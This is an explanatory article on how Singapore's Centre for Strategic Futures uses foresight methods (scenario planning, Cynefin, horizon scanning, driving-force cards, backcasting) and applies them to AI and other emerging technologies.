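# How Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures applies foresight methods to emerging technology

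## The Centre and the reasoning behind its toolkit

The Centre for Strategic Futures is a foresight unit in the Singapore government. It belongs to the Prime Minister's Office Strategy Group, which plans across all the ministries. Since 2009, the Centre has helped officials prepare for futures that nobody can forecast. Foresight here means thinking in a structured way about several possible futures to make better decisions now. *Who We Are*, on the Centre's website, lists its three jobs: building skills and tools for anticipation across the public service, studying trends and possible surprises, and getting the results to decision-makers.

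The Centre is small, with nine people working on futures in 2019, according to its slides *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019). They divided their work into scouting, challenging and growing. Scouting means looking for early signs of change and researching a few of them in depth. Challenging is mostly done with scenarios, which are structured stories of plausible futures that officials use to test their assumptions and plans. The Centre produces a national set every three to five years. Growing means training other officials. About 170 a year attended the Centre's FutureCraft courses, and the staff also ran at least one customised workshop a month and about eight sessions a year on leadership courses.

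Nearly all of this work is for people inside government. Permanent Secretaries, the most senior civil servants in the ministries, sit on the Centre's advisory board, their deputies meet in a Strategic Futures Network, and working-level staff have a forum called Sandbox. The public can read the Centre's handbook and its cards on long-term trends, but not the full national scenarios. The government no longer releases those, as RSPRC, a research centre at National Taiwan University, complains. Outsiders therefore have to judge the toolkit largely from the Centre's own description.

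### From the Ministry of Defence to the Prime Minister's Office

Singapore's futures work began in the Ministry of Defence in the late 1980s because the ministry buys equipment on cycles that require it to look 10 to 15 years ahead. Peter Ho, then a Deputy Secretary there and now the Centre's senior advisor, wrote a paper proposing scenario planning as the oil company Royal Dutch Shell practised it. The rest of the government tried the method in 1991 and approved it in 1993, according to the government's own history, the Public Service Division's *Conversations for the Future* (2011). In 1995 the work moved to a new Scenario Planning Office under the Prime Minister.

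That office launched the first national scenarios in 1997. The date seems reliable because the second volume of the Centre for Strategic Futures' history *Conversations for the Future* marks the scenarios' twentieth anniversary in 2017, and RSPRC also gives 1997.

In 2003 the government renamed the unit the Strategic Policy Office, to reflect closer ties between foresight and strategy. By then officials had begun to doubt the method. A national exercise took about two years, left little room for updates along the way, and relied on extending current trends. The Asian financial crisis of 1997, the arrests of Jemaah Islamiah militants and the SARS epidemic of 2003 had all come as surprises. The government added a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, and in December 2008 officials began outlining a "Centre for Strategic Anticipation" to bring the separate efforts together.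 It opened in early 2009 as the Centre for Strategic Futures, inside the Strategic Policy Office.

The Centre's latest move was in July 2015, when it joined the newly created Strategy Group. The Centre says the change gave it a better view of current policy concerns and so made its work easier to translate into policy. The OECD's *The Centre for Strategic Futures in Singapore* also credits this central position with giving the Centre access and legitimacy. But the Centre also wants to stay somewhat independent of the policy units' immediate concerns, and it has borrowed a description of Shell's scenario team, "tolerated but not embraced", for itself. Because it works so closely with the people who set priorities, it will probably find independence harder to maintain than tolerance.

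### Why foresight and not forecasts

The Centre's case for foresight starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, nobody knows which outcome will occur, but the odds are known or measurable. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn next year, but it can count how many burned in the last ten years. Under uncertainty, there are no such odds, and in the Centre's handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, uncertainty also means that nobody can specify the outcomes. The Centre complains that planners keep treating uncertainty as risk, and so produce precise numbers about things they cannot measure.

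Its practical rule is to use prediction while patterns hold and foresight when they break. The handbook lists electricity demand among the things planners can project. A grid operator who extrapolates from population and air-conditioning use will forecast demand well for years, then badly when a cluster of data centres arrives, because the relationship between those factors and demand has changed.

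The Centre also thinks patterns break more often than they used to, because there are more shocks, tighter connections and faster change. It gives examples, such as the ship that ran aground in the Suez Canal in 2021 and held up close to 12% of world trade, but it gives no count of shocks over time. The argument does not depend on this trend. It is enough that some patterns break and that officials cannot reliably tell beforehand which ones will.

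A forecaster would object that Knight's distinction is less sharp than this. People can assign probabilities to one-off events, and anyone can check over many such events whether those rated 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time. The Public Service Division partly agrees. It accepts that pandemics, financial crises and political upheavals can often be given a probability, and it says preparation is poor largely because officials discount the distant future too steeply, notice mainly what confirms their views, and have little incentive to pay for protection against events that may never come. If that is right, officials would often fail to use good forecasts too, and the case for foresight depends more on psychology than on Knight's distinction. A story about an empty port might move a minister to act when an estimate of 5% would not. This reading also fits the history's own standard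 for scenarios, that they should lead to better decisions but need not yield better predictions.

### Systems and feedback loops

Patterns break, on the Centre's account, because societies and economies are complex systems. The handbook lists five properties that make such systems hard to predict:

- Interconnectedness: a change in one part travels to others, as the Suez blockage went on to disrupt supply chains and feed inflation.
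- Emergence: the whole behaves differently from its parts. Starlings form huge coordinated flocks although each bird follows simple local rules.
- Nonlinearity: a small change can have an outsized effect, as when the loss of one species upsets a whole food chain.
- Adaptation: the parts adjust to each other. Hackers change tactics as defences improve.
- Feedback loops: effects act back on their causes, either amplifying or damping them. Panic buying worsens a shortage, and the shortage worsens the panic.

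Systems thinking means analysing an issue as interacting parts with loops of this kind, instead of as a list of separate causes. For example, drivers buy electric cars more readily where there are chargers, and companies build chargers where there are electric cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies add one charger for every ten new cars. If each new charger persuades eight people to buy a car, then 100 chargers lead to 800 cars, which lead to 80 more chargers, then 64, then about 51, and growth stops at roughly 500 chargers in total. If each charger persuades twelve people, the same 100 chargers lead to 120 more, then 144, and growth continues until something else limits it, such as grid capacity.

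The outcome depends on the multiplier per round, which is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, with the tipping point at 1. Because of the loop, a 50% rise in drivers' enthusiasm turns a niche product into a mass-market one, whereas a planner who found that rise in a survey would naturally expect only 50% more cars. A trend line drawn from the early sales would give little warning of the change.

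### Sorting situations with Cynefin

To tell predictable situations from unpredictable ones, the Centre uses the Cynefin framework (pronounced "kuh-nev-in"), which Dave Snowden, formerly of IBM, devised to sort situations by how cause and effect are related. The handbook's version has four domains.

| Domain | Cause and effect | Response | The handbook's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Stable and plain to anyone | Sense, categorise, respond: apply the established rule | Stopping at a red light |
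| Complicated | Real but not obvious; experts can find the link | Sense, analyse, respond: bring in specialists and compare options | Building a city bridge |
| Complex | Shifting as people react; patterns show only in hindsight | Probe, sense, respond: run small experiments that are safe to fail, then expand what works | Reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 |
| Chaotic | No discernible link | Act, sense, respond: restore order first, learn afterwards | A flood in a district with no history of flooding |

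The order of the verbs matters most because it tells an official when to act. In the clear and complicated domains, an official can look first and act later. In a complex situation, there is little to see until somebody tries something, and in a chaotic one, waiting to understand makes matters worse.

*Our Approach*, on the Centre's website, still lists five domains: simple (the older name for clear), complicated, complex, chaotic and disorder. Disorder is Snowden's term for not knowing which of the other four applies. The 2011 history had already left it out of its diagram, so the mismatch is probably a difference in presentation, not a change of mind. It's a pity to lose disorder, though, because most people start there with a new technology and tend to get out by assuming they face the kind of problem they were trained to solve.

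Governing artificial intelligence is a fair test of the scheme, because the work spreads over several domains. Finding out whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones is complicated. It takes statisticians, and they may argue about method, but the tool holds still while they study it and competent people will mostly converge. Checking how often a medical-imaging model misses tumours is similar. What happens to hiring once every firm has such a tool is complex: applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the software, firms change what they ask for, universities change what they teach, and each group is reacting to the others. (A cyberattack in progress that uses AI may be chaotic, and the first job is to cut off access.)

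Officials who mistake a complex problem for a complicated one confidently make rules that stop working. For example, an education ministry might treat AI-written homework as a problem for experts, who find software that catches 95% of machine-written essays in a trial. The ministry buys it for every school. Within a term, students have learned to reword the output, teachers are accusing honest pupils who write stiffly, and the 95% figure, though accurate in the trial, no longer holds. Probing would have meant trying several approaches in a few schools, such as oral exams in one and open use of AI in another, and watching how students responded before choosing a policy.

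The Centre's main worry is overconfident planners, so it understandably pays less attention to the opposite mistake, which is using uncertainty as an excuse to skip an analysis that could be done. A hospital makes this mistake if it "experiments" with a diagnostic model on patients when it could have tested the model on a thousand old scans with known diagnoses.

Cynefin also handles irreversible decisions badly. It recommends probing complex situations with experiments that are safe to fail, but some moves in AI cannot be undone. Once a developer has put a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) online, nobody can recall the copies. The consequences of such a release are complex, but the developer can probe them only in a weaker form, such as by giving a few testers access first. Cynefin sorts situations by how predictable they are, not by how bad or permanent a mistake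 would be. That seems a serious gap for AI policy, and an official would have to use another method to fill it.

### The six purposes of Scenario Planning Plus

Cynefin also helps explain why the Centre widened its toolkit. According to the Public Service Division, some analysts think scenario planning works best in the simple and complicated domains, whereas the shocks around 2000 came from the complex and chaotic ones. The Centre kept scenario planning as the core and added tools for sudden events and for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may become important. It called the result Scenario Planning Plus (SP+).

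The toolkit serves six purposes, each with several tools. A ministry that was wondering about AI tutors in schools might go through them like this:

1. Defining focus. The ministry uses Cynefin to establish what sort of problem it has. Whether the tutor gets its algebra right is complicated; what becomes of the teacher's role is complex.
2. Environmental scanning. Here the tool is Emerging Issues Analysis, in which staff ask leading thinkers in various sectors what they see coming. Some of those people should work nowhere near education.
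3. Sense-making. Driving forces analysis takes the significant trends already visible, asks how a trigger event could alter them, and ranks them by their effect on the people concerned. Falling birth rates and spending on private tuition would be likely candidates.
4. Developing possible futures. Scenario planning belongs here, and so does backcasting, which starts from a desired or feared future and works back to the steps that lead to it. The ministry might start from a 2040 in which only richer children have human teachers, and ask which decisions brought that about.
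5. Designing strategies. In a war game, teams play out a strategy inside a fictional scenario. One team could play the tutoring company that triples its price once the schools depend on it.
6. Monitoring. An early warning system tracks indicators that one of the futures is arriving, for instance the share of pupils who no longer take questions to a teacher.

The OECD describes the six purposes as phases that officials go through repeatedly. In practice, agencies also use single tools on their own. Backcasting was especially popular in the early training courses, and when senior decision-makers tried it at a workshop in May 2010, several said it had raised issues they had not considered before, particularly social ones. The six purposes give officials a sensible order of work, but much less help in deciding whether to start a project, how much of each phase to do, or when to stop.

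### What, so what, now what

The Centre's 2026 handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, covers those matters at length. The Centre published it on 24 February and describes it as an updated understanding of foresight, written mainly for people who do this work in the public sector. Its first part, Foundations, explains what foresight is. Forms describes the kinds of project an organisation can run, with twelve case studies from Singapore and abroad. Footholds, the practical part, organises the work around three questions instead of the six purposes.

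"What" is the search for signs of change, roughly what SP+ calls environmental scanning. "So what" covers sense-making and possible futures. Staff work out what the changes would mean for particular groups, for example with a futures wheel, a diagram that maps the first-, second- and third-order consequences of an event. In "Now what", the team agrees which opportunities and threats matter most, draws up mutually exclusive options, tests them against the futures it has developed, and gets a formal commitment to act. This stage also includes monitoring, partly because watching a development can be a reasonable alternative to acting on it.

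Defining focus has become a checklist that comes before all three questions, and it is the only part of Footholds that the Centre asks everyone to read. A team must write down why it is doing the project, which decisions it will inform, who will use the results, and who doesn't believe in the project and why. The accompanying flow chart includes stopping as an acceptable outcome. Another chapter covers engaging other people through methods such as workshops and fictional newspapers.

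The handbook now places Cynefin in Foundations, as part of the argument about the limits of prediction, and treats scenarios as one of several ways to explore the future. Its glossary has no entry for SP+, although the Centre's website still lists the six purposes below its link to the handbook. The two schemes are compatible, and an official could use either. But the three questions make it harder to stop halfway, because they follow what the eventual user needs rather than the analyst's tasks, as SP+ does. A ministry with forty well-documented signals about AI tutors has answered "what". It still has to work out which pupils would gain or lose, and then whether to sign a five-year contract with the supplier or a one-year contract that it can leave.

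## Horizon scanning and driving forces

Work on "what" begins with horizon scanning, the systematic search for weak signals. The Centre for Strategic Futures tells scanners to leave out general trends and descriptive facts. A weak signal differs from a trend mostly in how much evidence there is. If one law school stopped setting essays because it could not tell who wrote them, that would be a weak signal, a small but real change that could mean a great deal or nothing. It would be part of a trend if the share of law schools doing the same had risen for three years, giving the change a direction and a rate. A driving force is a trend significant and durable enough to keep shaping the future. In this example, it might be the automation of professional writing, which would also affect courts, newspapers and ministries.

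Weak signals are hard to separate from trends in practice. For a project on urban mobility, the Centre suggests checking whether the number of applications for licences to operate autonomous vehicles is changing, but a changing number is already close to a trend. The first application from an unlikely applicant, such as a nursing home, would be a better weak signal, though it would barely affect the total.

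### From a question to a driving force

The procedure in the Centre's handbook starts with an open question. The ministry considering AI tutors could ask "How might children learn outside school?", which covers video games, grandparents and private tuition. "Will AI tutors replace teachers by 2035?" would be a poor choice because it calls for a forecast and leaves out everything beyond the classroom. If the question is too broad, it brings in more material than the team can handle, so the Centre expects people to revise the question as they read.

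Two frameworks help the team decide where to look. STEEPLE lists seven domains: social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal and ethical. Pace Layers, by the American writer Stewart Brand, sorts the parts of a society by how fast they change, from fashion through commerce, infrastructure, governance and culture to nature. For example, a homework app can spread in weeks, exam rules take years to change, and parents' ideas about a teacher's role may take a generation. The Centre recommends starting with cheap sources such as newsletters and social media, and searching in more than one language. The team can then use the frameworks to check its coverage, since a team with thirty technological signals and no legal ones has probably read too narrowly.

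The scanner then tests each candidate with questions like these:

- Would it surprise most people in the organisation, or make them uncomfortable?
- Does it break with an established pattern, and is there a plausible path by which it could come to matter?
- Is the timing right? Something concrete must have happened, but it should not yet be influencing current operations.
- Is it turning up in several unconnected places?
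- Does it hint at a deeper shift, for example in values or power?

Some of these criteria conflict, since a development that has appeared in six countries is less likely to surprise anyone, and the Centre sets no pass mark. It wants scanners to be sensitive enough to catch novel signals and strict enough to keep out noise, which is difficult because so few candidates matter. As an invented example, if a team reads 1,000 items a year and ten will turn out to be important, a generous scanner who keeps eight of the ten and a tenth of the rest has 107 signals, of which about one in thirteen matters. A strict scanner who keeps five of the ten and 2% of the rest has about 25, of which one in five matters, but misses half of the important items. When reading takes little time and a miss could do serious harm, as with a new disease, the generous scanner does better. The Centre warns beginners that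 "when you know nothing, everything sounds new", which is why they are often generous by accident.

For each signal kept, the scanner writes down what happened before saying what it might mean. For example, the scanner might record that a tuition centre replaced its Saturday maths teachers with software and halved its fees, and then interpret this as a sign that AI is replacing teachers. A colleague who sees only the interpretation would not know to ask whether the centre had failed to find any maths teachers. The interpretation should cover why the scanner chose the signal, what could follow from it, and who would be affected.

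Finally, the team connects its signals. It can trace the consequences of each one with a futures wheel and see where they reinforce or block each other. It can also group signals by affinity, since several that point the same way may belong to one driving force. Many of the mistakes probably happen here, because people find patterns easily and a scanner who already believes in a driving force will have kept the signals that fit it. The Centre advises scanning with other people, which helps if they read different things, since ten officials who saw the same story in the same newsletter have found only one signal.

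### Emerging Strategic Issues and a newsletter

The Centre develops some of its findings into Emerging Strategic Issues, which are larger than single signals but still early enough that agencies may not be following them. In August 2013, it put 48 of these issues on cards in its *ESI Project 2.0*. According to the introduction to its *Future Deck*, the issues came from the Centre's research, interviews with specialists and discussions in a multi-agency team. Officials could use the cards to choose research topics, examine effects on policy or write scenarios.

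The technology examples in the Centre's *Foresight 2017* include a neuroscience economy and the failure of satellites. Neither issue clearly belongs to one ministry. Phone networks, ships and payment systems rely on satellites for position or time, so a failure would affect the transport and finance ministries even though neither runs a satellite. A headset that measures employees' attention could interest health, labour and privacy regulators, and each might reasonably leave it to the others.

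The Smart Nation Strategy Office and National AI Group at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information produce CTRL+ALT+FUTURE, a fortnightly newsletter for the public service. According to a case study by the Centre for Strategic Futures, each issue has a short editorial and three or four signals about digital technology, with their implications for government, and takes a few hours to put together. The signals in an issue were originally unrelated, but the team found that readers remembered more when the signals shared a theme, and that themes made it easier to respond to events. Days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-source AI model R1 in January 2025, the team published an issue on open-source software and what it meant for government.

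By then R1 was news around the world, so the issue was useful for getting officials to think about "so what" while they were paying attention, rather than as an early warning. Themes may also have a drawback, because the oddest signals are the least likely to fit one. To measure results, the ministry tracks readership and sign-ups, and the case study also reports a more concrete result. After an issue profiled LionGuard, a tool built by the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) to detect harmful text, the ministry invited its developers to present it to a senior leader.

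### The security secretariat's scanning programme

The National Security Coordination Secretariat, which like the Centre is in the Prime Minister's Office, ran Singapore's most controversial scanning effort, the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS). Interface's *Government Foresight* (2013), an interview with the programme's director, Lock Pin Chew, places the programme's office in the Secretariat. The Centre's Ng (2013), in *Whole-of government integrated risk management in Singapore*, presented RAHS as a way to detect emerging threats and opportunities and as a technology platform for collaboration.

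The idea for Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) system came partly from the United States. In 2002 Peter Ho, then at the Ministry of Defence, met John Poindexter, a former US National Security Advisor who was developing a system called Total Information Awareness. It was to gather emails, phone logs, airline bookings, card payments and medical reports, and search them for signs that terrorists were preparing an attack. SARS reached Singapore a few months later and killed 33 people, and the government set up RAHS on Poindexter's design. *The Social Laboratory*, a 2014 *Foreign Policy* article by the American journalist Shane Harris, gives this account, and Techdirt's *Singapore's Precarious Surveillance State The Envy Of US Intelligence Agencies* quotes it at length. The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)*, a critical exhibition text, also names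 Poindexter as a consultant.

S. Jayakumar, the Deputy Prime Minister responsible for national security, explained the RAHS software to Parliament in April 2007 (Siew, 2007, *Questions for Oral Answer*). Analysts model how a threat might develop, the tools collect and organise data, and the software matches the data against the models to find emerging trends and anomalies. Analysts can also share their work with others abroad. For example, a model of an epidemic might include rising sales of fever medicine, more absences from school and reports of unusual pneumonia in a neighbouring country. If two of the three appeared together, the software could alert an analyst. Jayakumar said that RAHS was not for predicting specific events and would never replace a trained analyst. Because the software relies on models, matching works best on threats that somebody has already imagined, but the signals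 analysts most want to find are often ones that nobody has modelled.

Harris criticised RAHS for spreading far beyond security. He reported that ministries were using its analysis for budgets, immigration policy, housing and school planning, and wanted to study Facebook and Twitter posts to "gauge the nation's mood". He also found American officials who envied Singapore because it could do this without strong privacy laws to restrict it.

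The government does not seem to have replied to the article. The closest thing to an official answer came seven years earlier, in the same 2007 exchange. Siew Kum Hong, then a nominated member of Parliament, asked whether RAHS collected information that could identify people. Jayakumar said, "I stand to be corrected", but according to his briefings it did not collect specific information about individuals. If it ever did, he said, the government would be mindful of their privacy. Siew found this inconclusive and guessed that agencies shared only metadata through RAHS and kept any personal records to themselves.

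Jayakumar and Harris could both have been right. RAHS was still in development in 2007, and it could have started with news reports and added social media later. Some of the surveillance described in the *Foreign Policy* article, such as street cameras and identity checks for SIM cards, is separate from RAHS. The reporting is good evidence that RAHS became a general planning tool, but weaker evidence that it held files on individuals. A published list of its data sources would do more to settle that question than another assurance. The distinction also matters for judging the Centre, because the scanning described in its handbook consists of people reading and talking, and needs no personal data.

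### How the Centre compiles driving forces

Besides grouping signals, the Centre identifies driving forces for its national work by interviewing stakeholders over several rounds and clustering what they say into broad forces, as it explains in its *Driving Forces Cards* (2022). It uses interviews so that the resulting scenarios address each group's main concerns. However, they are likely to miss a force that worries none of the interviewees, so scanning has to make up for that.

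Each force contains predetermined elements, which are likely to stay stable and predictable, and critical uncertainties, which could plausibly develop in several ways. Ageing shows the difference. On one of its cards, the Centre expects one in four Singaporeans to be 65 or older by 2035, up from one in eight in 2015. Everyone in that group was already at least 45 in 2015, so migration and death rates can change the figure only somewhat. It is uncertain whether smaller families will still be able to look after their elderly. A plan should take the predetermined elements as given and allow for several outcomes for the uncertainties.

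### The 2035 deck

The Centre for Strategic Futures publishes its driving forces as cards. The Strategy Group's *Driving Forces Cards 2035*, published in December 2016, has suits for technology, the economy, the global environment and Singaporean society. Each card has sections on the current situation, what is known and what is not. Six of the cards deal with AI, automation or digital life.

| Card | What the Centre treated as known | What it left open |
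|---|---|---|
| Human Substitution | Machines that take over human jobs will keep getting better and cheaper | "Will humans be displaced higher up the value chain or replaced entirely?" |
| Human Augmentation | Technologies such as bionic limbs and genetic screening will improve and fall in price | Which human skills will still matter at work |
| Info-Flows | Companies with a lot of data have gained influence | "Who will control information and how will it be used?" |
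| The Future of the Internet | Investment and technical progress will continue | Whether the internet will "fragment into incompatible blocs" |
| Digital Barons and Talent Superhubs | Digital companies and skilled people will gather in a few cities | Whether Singapore will have enough technical talent of its own |
| People as Businesses | Contract workers are sometimes cheaper than employees | "How pervasive will new work arrangements be?" |

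The questions on the cards have aged better than some of the claims under "what we know." As evidence for Human Substitution, the Centre wrote that IBM's Watson could already diagnose patients about as accurately as doctors or better. Watson disappointed many hospitals, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. The Centre was right about the general direction, but a company's showcase was weak evidence, and a team using the cards would have done well to question the "what we know" section too.

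### The 2040 deck

The Centre made its next deck in 2021, with 17 driving forces and five wildcards. It had spent part of 2020 on the medium-term effects of COVID-19 and then decided that demographic change and disruptive technologies might matter at least as much in the long run. Parkash (2022), in *A World Reaching Inflection Point*, the paper that goes with the deck, draws out five themes that cut across the forces:

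- The "Digireal" is coalescing. This is the Centre's word for the zone where physical and digital life blend, as when people make friends through avatars.
- Physical constraints are inescapable. Digital technology still needs energy, minerals and land.
- Power and influence are mutable. Technology companies, cities and online movements are gaining powers that states used to hold.
- Interconnectedness is evolving. Countries may rely more on themselves or their neighbours for goods, while political causes spread across borders online.
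- Societal values and beliefs are under renegotiation, with inequality as a major cause.

The deck also sorts the forces into three clusters, by whether they change the wider context, institutions or daily life. The Centre encourages teams to re-sort them in whatever way helps.

The Centre for Strategic Futures' 2016 cards had a separate suit for technology, in which AI featured mainly as a competitor for jobs. By 2021, the Centre had spread technology across its themes. In the theme called the Digireal, AI animates bots that people may come to know on a "personal, relational level", and some people struggle with the idea of AI personhood. The earlier Human Substitution card had included AIs that replace friends and romantic partners as an example, but companionship was now a main topic.

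Energy was a much bigger change. The 2021 paper reports that the computing used to train large AI models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every 3.4 months by the end. It adds that training a large model can emit nearly five times as much carbon as an average American car does in its lifetime. That estimate came from an unusually energy-intensive automated search for a model's design, so it overstates the emissions from ordinary training at the time. The Centre still had good reason to connect AI with electricity. It also connected AI's infrastructure with corporate power, noting that four American companies controlled 67% of the world's cloud infrastructure.

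The Centre's 2016 deck looks more perceptive about jobs than its 2021 deck. The 2016 deck listed lawyers among the people whom algorithms could replace. The 2021 deck said that technology, capital and highly skilled labour were prospering while blue-collar work was hollowed out. Generative AI has since changed which jobs seem most at risk. *AI, Technology & Singapore* (2025), an article in the Civil Service College's journal *Ethos*, reports that experts now consider white-collar work more exposed than manual labour, and warns that well-paid professionals could become a new vulnerable group.

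That article is not a Centre deck, but it lists three driving forces of its own: changes to jobs, a less trustworthy information environment, and rivalry between the great powers. In July 2026, the Centre's cards page still listed the 2040 deck as the latest. The next deck should appear soon if the Centre keeps to its interval of three to five years.

### A worked example

The Centre's February 2026 handbook mentions four AI developments that can illustrate the grouping step. The grouping and conclusions here are not the Centre's.

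1. GovTech has a tool called AIBots for building chatbots.
2. The Central Provident Fund Board, which runs Singapore's compulsory savings scheme, has an internal AI tool called ChatCentral.
3. GovTech has built LionGuard to detect harmful text.
4. DeepSeek has released R1 openly, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

An official might interpret these developments as each lowering the cost for a public agency of having AI that it controls, and name the driving force "Agencies make their own AI". They are no longer weak signals for GovTech, because its staff already work with the tools. They could still count as weak signals for a small agency that has always bought its software from a supplier.

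Some of this force is predetermined. R1 will stay available to anyone who has downloaded it, and officials who have built one chatbot will probably want to build another. It is uncertain whether developers will keep releasing their strongest models openly, and who will be responsible when a chatbot that officials built themselves gives a pensioner the wrong advice.

Testing an element in an unfavourable scenario helps check whether it is predetermined. In one of the *Ethos* scenarios, the split between the United States and China deepens until major cloud companies restrict their services in countries that have not taken a side. The agency would still have its copy of R1 but might have nowhere to run it, because it had rented its computing from one of those companies. The model is therefore a predetermined element, but access to computing is a critical uncertainty that an agency planning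 only around the model would miss.

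## Scenarios, wildcards and black swans

The Centre for Strategic Futures uses scenarios to plan for more than one answer to a critical uncertainty, such as whether an agency will still be able to rent computing from abroad. A scenario describes a plausible future, whether or not it is likely or welcome. A forecast is a claim that can be checked later, such as that 8% of Singapore's clerical jobs will disappear by 2035, and a vision is a future somebody wants, such as one where every displaced clerk has found better work.

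The Centre for Strategic Futures explains the range of futures with the Futures Cone, a diagram by Joseph Voros that widens from the present. Forecasts work best near the middle, among the projected and probable futures. Scenarios explore the plausible and possible futures further out, and preposterous futures lie at the edge. Preferable futures can be anywhere in the cone, and a vision is a choice among them.

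The Centre warns that a single set of scenarios cannot both open people's minds to many futures and describe the one to pursue or avoid, so it suggests exploring many first. Adam Kahane, who facilitated the Mont Fleur scenarios in South Africa in the 1990s, separates the two aims less strictly. *Foresight*, a glossary for officials from the Centre and the Civil Service College, describes how he has participants write scenarios partly to influence the future and agree on one they want. Exploring many futures first seems safer inside a government, where people who expect a scenario to become policy will probably argue for the one that suits their department.

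### Two uncertainties, four futures

The 2x2 matrix is a common way to build scenarios. A team picks the two uncertainties that matter most to its decision and draws them as crossing axes, with opposite outcomes at the ends of each. Each of the four quadrants combines one outcome from each axis, and the team writes a story for each quadrant about how the world got there and who gained or lost. At a workshop in September 2025, the Centre used axes such as changes in supply chains and the behaviour of businesses.

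The axes should be fairly independent. A team that crosses economic growth with unemployment will struggle to fill two of its quadrants, because booms with mass unemployment and slumps with full employment are both rare. The futurist James Dator's Alternative Futures method instead starts from four archetypes: growth, discipline, collapse and transformation. The Centre was drafting three national scenarios in late 2016 and presented them in a ten-minute video drama and an immersive game, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2017* (2017).

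Officials can then "wind-tunnel" a policy by testing it, unchanged, in different scenarios. In the glossary's example, a policy that solves 95% of a problem today solves only 60% of it in one scenario and creates perverse incentives in another.

### An illustration: retraining in four AI futures

Suppose a ministry looks ahead to 2035 as it decides how to subsidise retraining for workers over 40. This example is not the Centre's, and its numbers are invented.

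The first axis is how far AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, work unsupervised. At one end, a person approves each piece of work because the law requires it or mistakes would be too serious. At the other, agents run a payroll department for months without anyone checking their work. The second axis is whether a few companies control the strongest models or many suppliers offer them. Both axes relate to changes to jobs and rivalry between the great powers, which are driving forces in the Civil Service College's *AI, Technology & Singapore*.

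- Many suppliers, supervised agents: small firms buy cheap agents and hire people to check them. A former payroll clerk who can audit an agent's work has a choice of employers.
- Few suppliers, supervised agents: the checking jobs exist, but each course teaches one company's system and goes out of date when the company redesigns it.
- Many suppliers, unsupervised agents: most of the checking jobs disappear. The clerk can start a one-person business with a team of agents, but so can everyone else.
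- Few suppliers, unsupervised agents: the jobs disappear and most of the savings go to foreign companies, so there is less tax revenue to pay for any subsidy.

The ministry is comparing two courses. The long one costs 20,000 dollars per trainee and adds 800 dollars a month to the pay of those who find a job that uses the skill. The short one costs 5,000 dollars and adds 400 dollars a month. In the first future, 80% of trainees find such a job and the skill stays useful for 72 months, so the long course raises pay by an average of 0.8 × 800 × 72 = 46,080 dollars per trainee, or 26,080 after subtracting the cost of the course.

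| Future | Trainees who find a job | Months the skill lasts | Long course, net gain | Short course, net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers, supervised | 80% | 72 | 26,080 | 18,040 |
| Few suppliers, supervised | 80% | 36 | 3,040 | 6,520 |
| Many suppliers, unsupervised | 50% | 18 | −12,800 | −1,400 |
| Few suppliers, unsupervised | 30% | 18 | −15,680 | −2,840 |

If the ministry had forecast only the first future, it would have bought the long course. The short course is more robust because it does better in the other three and never loses much, and the ministry can see this without agreeing on how likely each future is. But neither course pays for itself once agents work unsupervised, so the ministry would need another policy ready for that case, such as topping up the wages of people who move to worse-paid jobs.

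Singapore's actual scheme, SkillsFuture, is closer to a series of short courses. It is meant to make lifelong learning normal, because the government cannot always predict which workers the economy will need. That is a sensible response to uncertainty about future jobs, but it helps much less if workers have no new jobs to move into.

Backcasting would start from one of these futures and work towards the present. For example, in the fourth future, a 48-year-old former clerk has finished three courses by 2035 and is still out of work. Employers stopped hiring people to check agents in 2033, after insurers began to cover the mistakes of unsupervised agents in 2031. The Centre for Strategic Futures and Civil Service College list three things to look for in such a chain:

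- Critical nodes, without which the future may not arise. The insurers' decision is one, and officials could watch for it.
- Missing steps. Something must have persuaded the insurers, perhaps several years of claims data.
- Unintended consequences. The subsidy itself may have drawn people into checking jobs that were about to disappear.

The National Security Research Centre developed a version of this for feared futures. Its analysts merge the separate paths into one map, then monitor current events against it.

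### What a matrix can hide

The retraining example leaves out whether customers will still want to deal with people. If families insist on human carers even where machines could do the job, a clerk who retrains as a carer might have an 80% chance of a job and use the skill for 72 months in all four futures. The long course would then gain 26,080 dollars in every row of the table, and the ministry's conclusion would be wrong. The ministry could not have learned this from the matrix, because the team fixed the axes at the start.

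A third axis makes eight futures and a fourth makes sixteen, more than most people can keep in mind. Morphological analysis is one way to handle this. A team lists several uncertainties with a few outcomes each, then discards the contradictory combinations. This takes longer and still covers only the uncertainties the team listed.

In 2012, the Institute of Policy Studies at the National University of Singapore ran a scenario project called IPS Prism. Its participants chose three forces that they thought would matter most over the next decade: trust in government, society's idea of success, and who receives help and rewards. Their three scenarios described a pro-business state with high inequality, a generous welfare state, and a society that largely organised itself. The forces were reasonable choices after the 2011 elections, when voters had begun to question old assumptions about government,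 but they did not include a pandemic, which dominated the last years of that decade.

The more general objection to scenarios is that they cannot be shown to be wrong. If 20% of clerical jobs disappear, a forecaster who predicted 8% is clearly wrong, but someone who wrote four scenarios can point to the nearest one or say that none was a prediction.

Practitioners accept this and reply that prediction was never the purpose, as the Centre for Strategic Futures does in its history. The Centre says of Prism that people who return to old scenarios can learn from them, no matter how much events have differed from the stories.

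That is a fair answer, but if scenarios are worth having because they improve decisions, somebody should be able to point to decisions they improved. A set of scenarios can also fail when events fall outside all of them, and outsiders could record those failures. If a government reviewed each set after ten years and published what every scenario had missed, it would at least learn which kinds of uncertainty it tends to leave out.

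### Preposterous Futures

In 2025, the Applied Simulation and Training (CAST) team at the Civil Service College, which trains Singapore's officials, ran an exercise called Preposterous Futures for the college's senior managers and specialists. The exercise deliberately explored the edge of the cone, looking at how AI might disrupt learning in the public service. The Centre for Strategic Futures includes it among its case studies, and CAST helped write the text.

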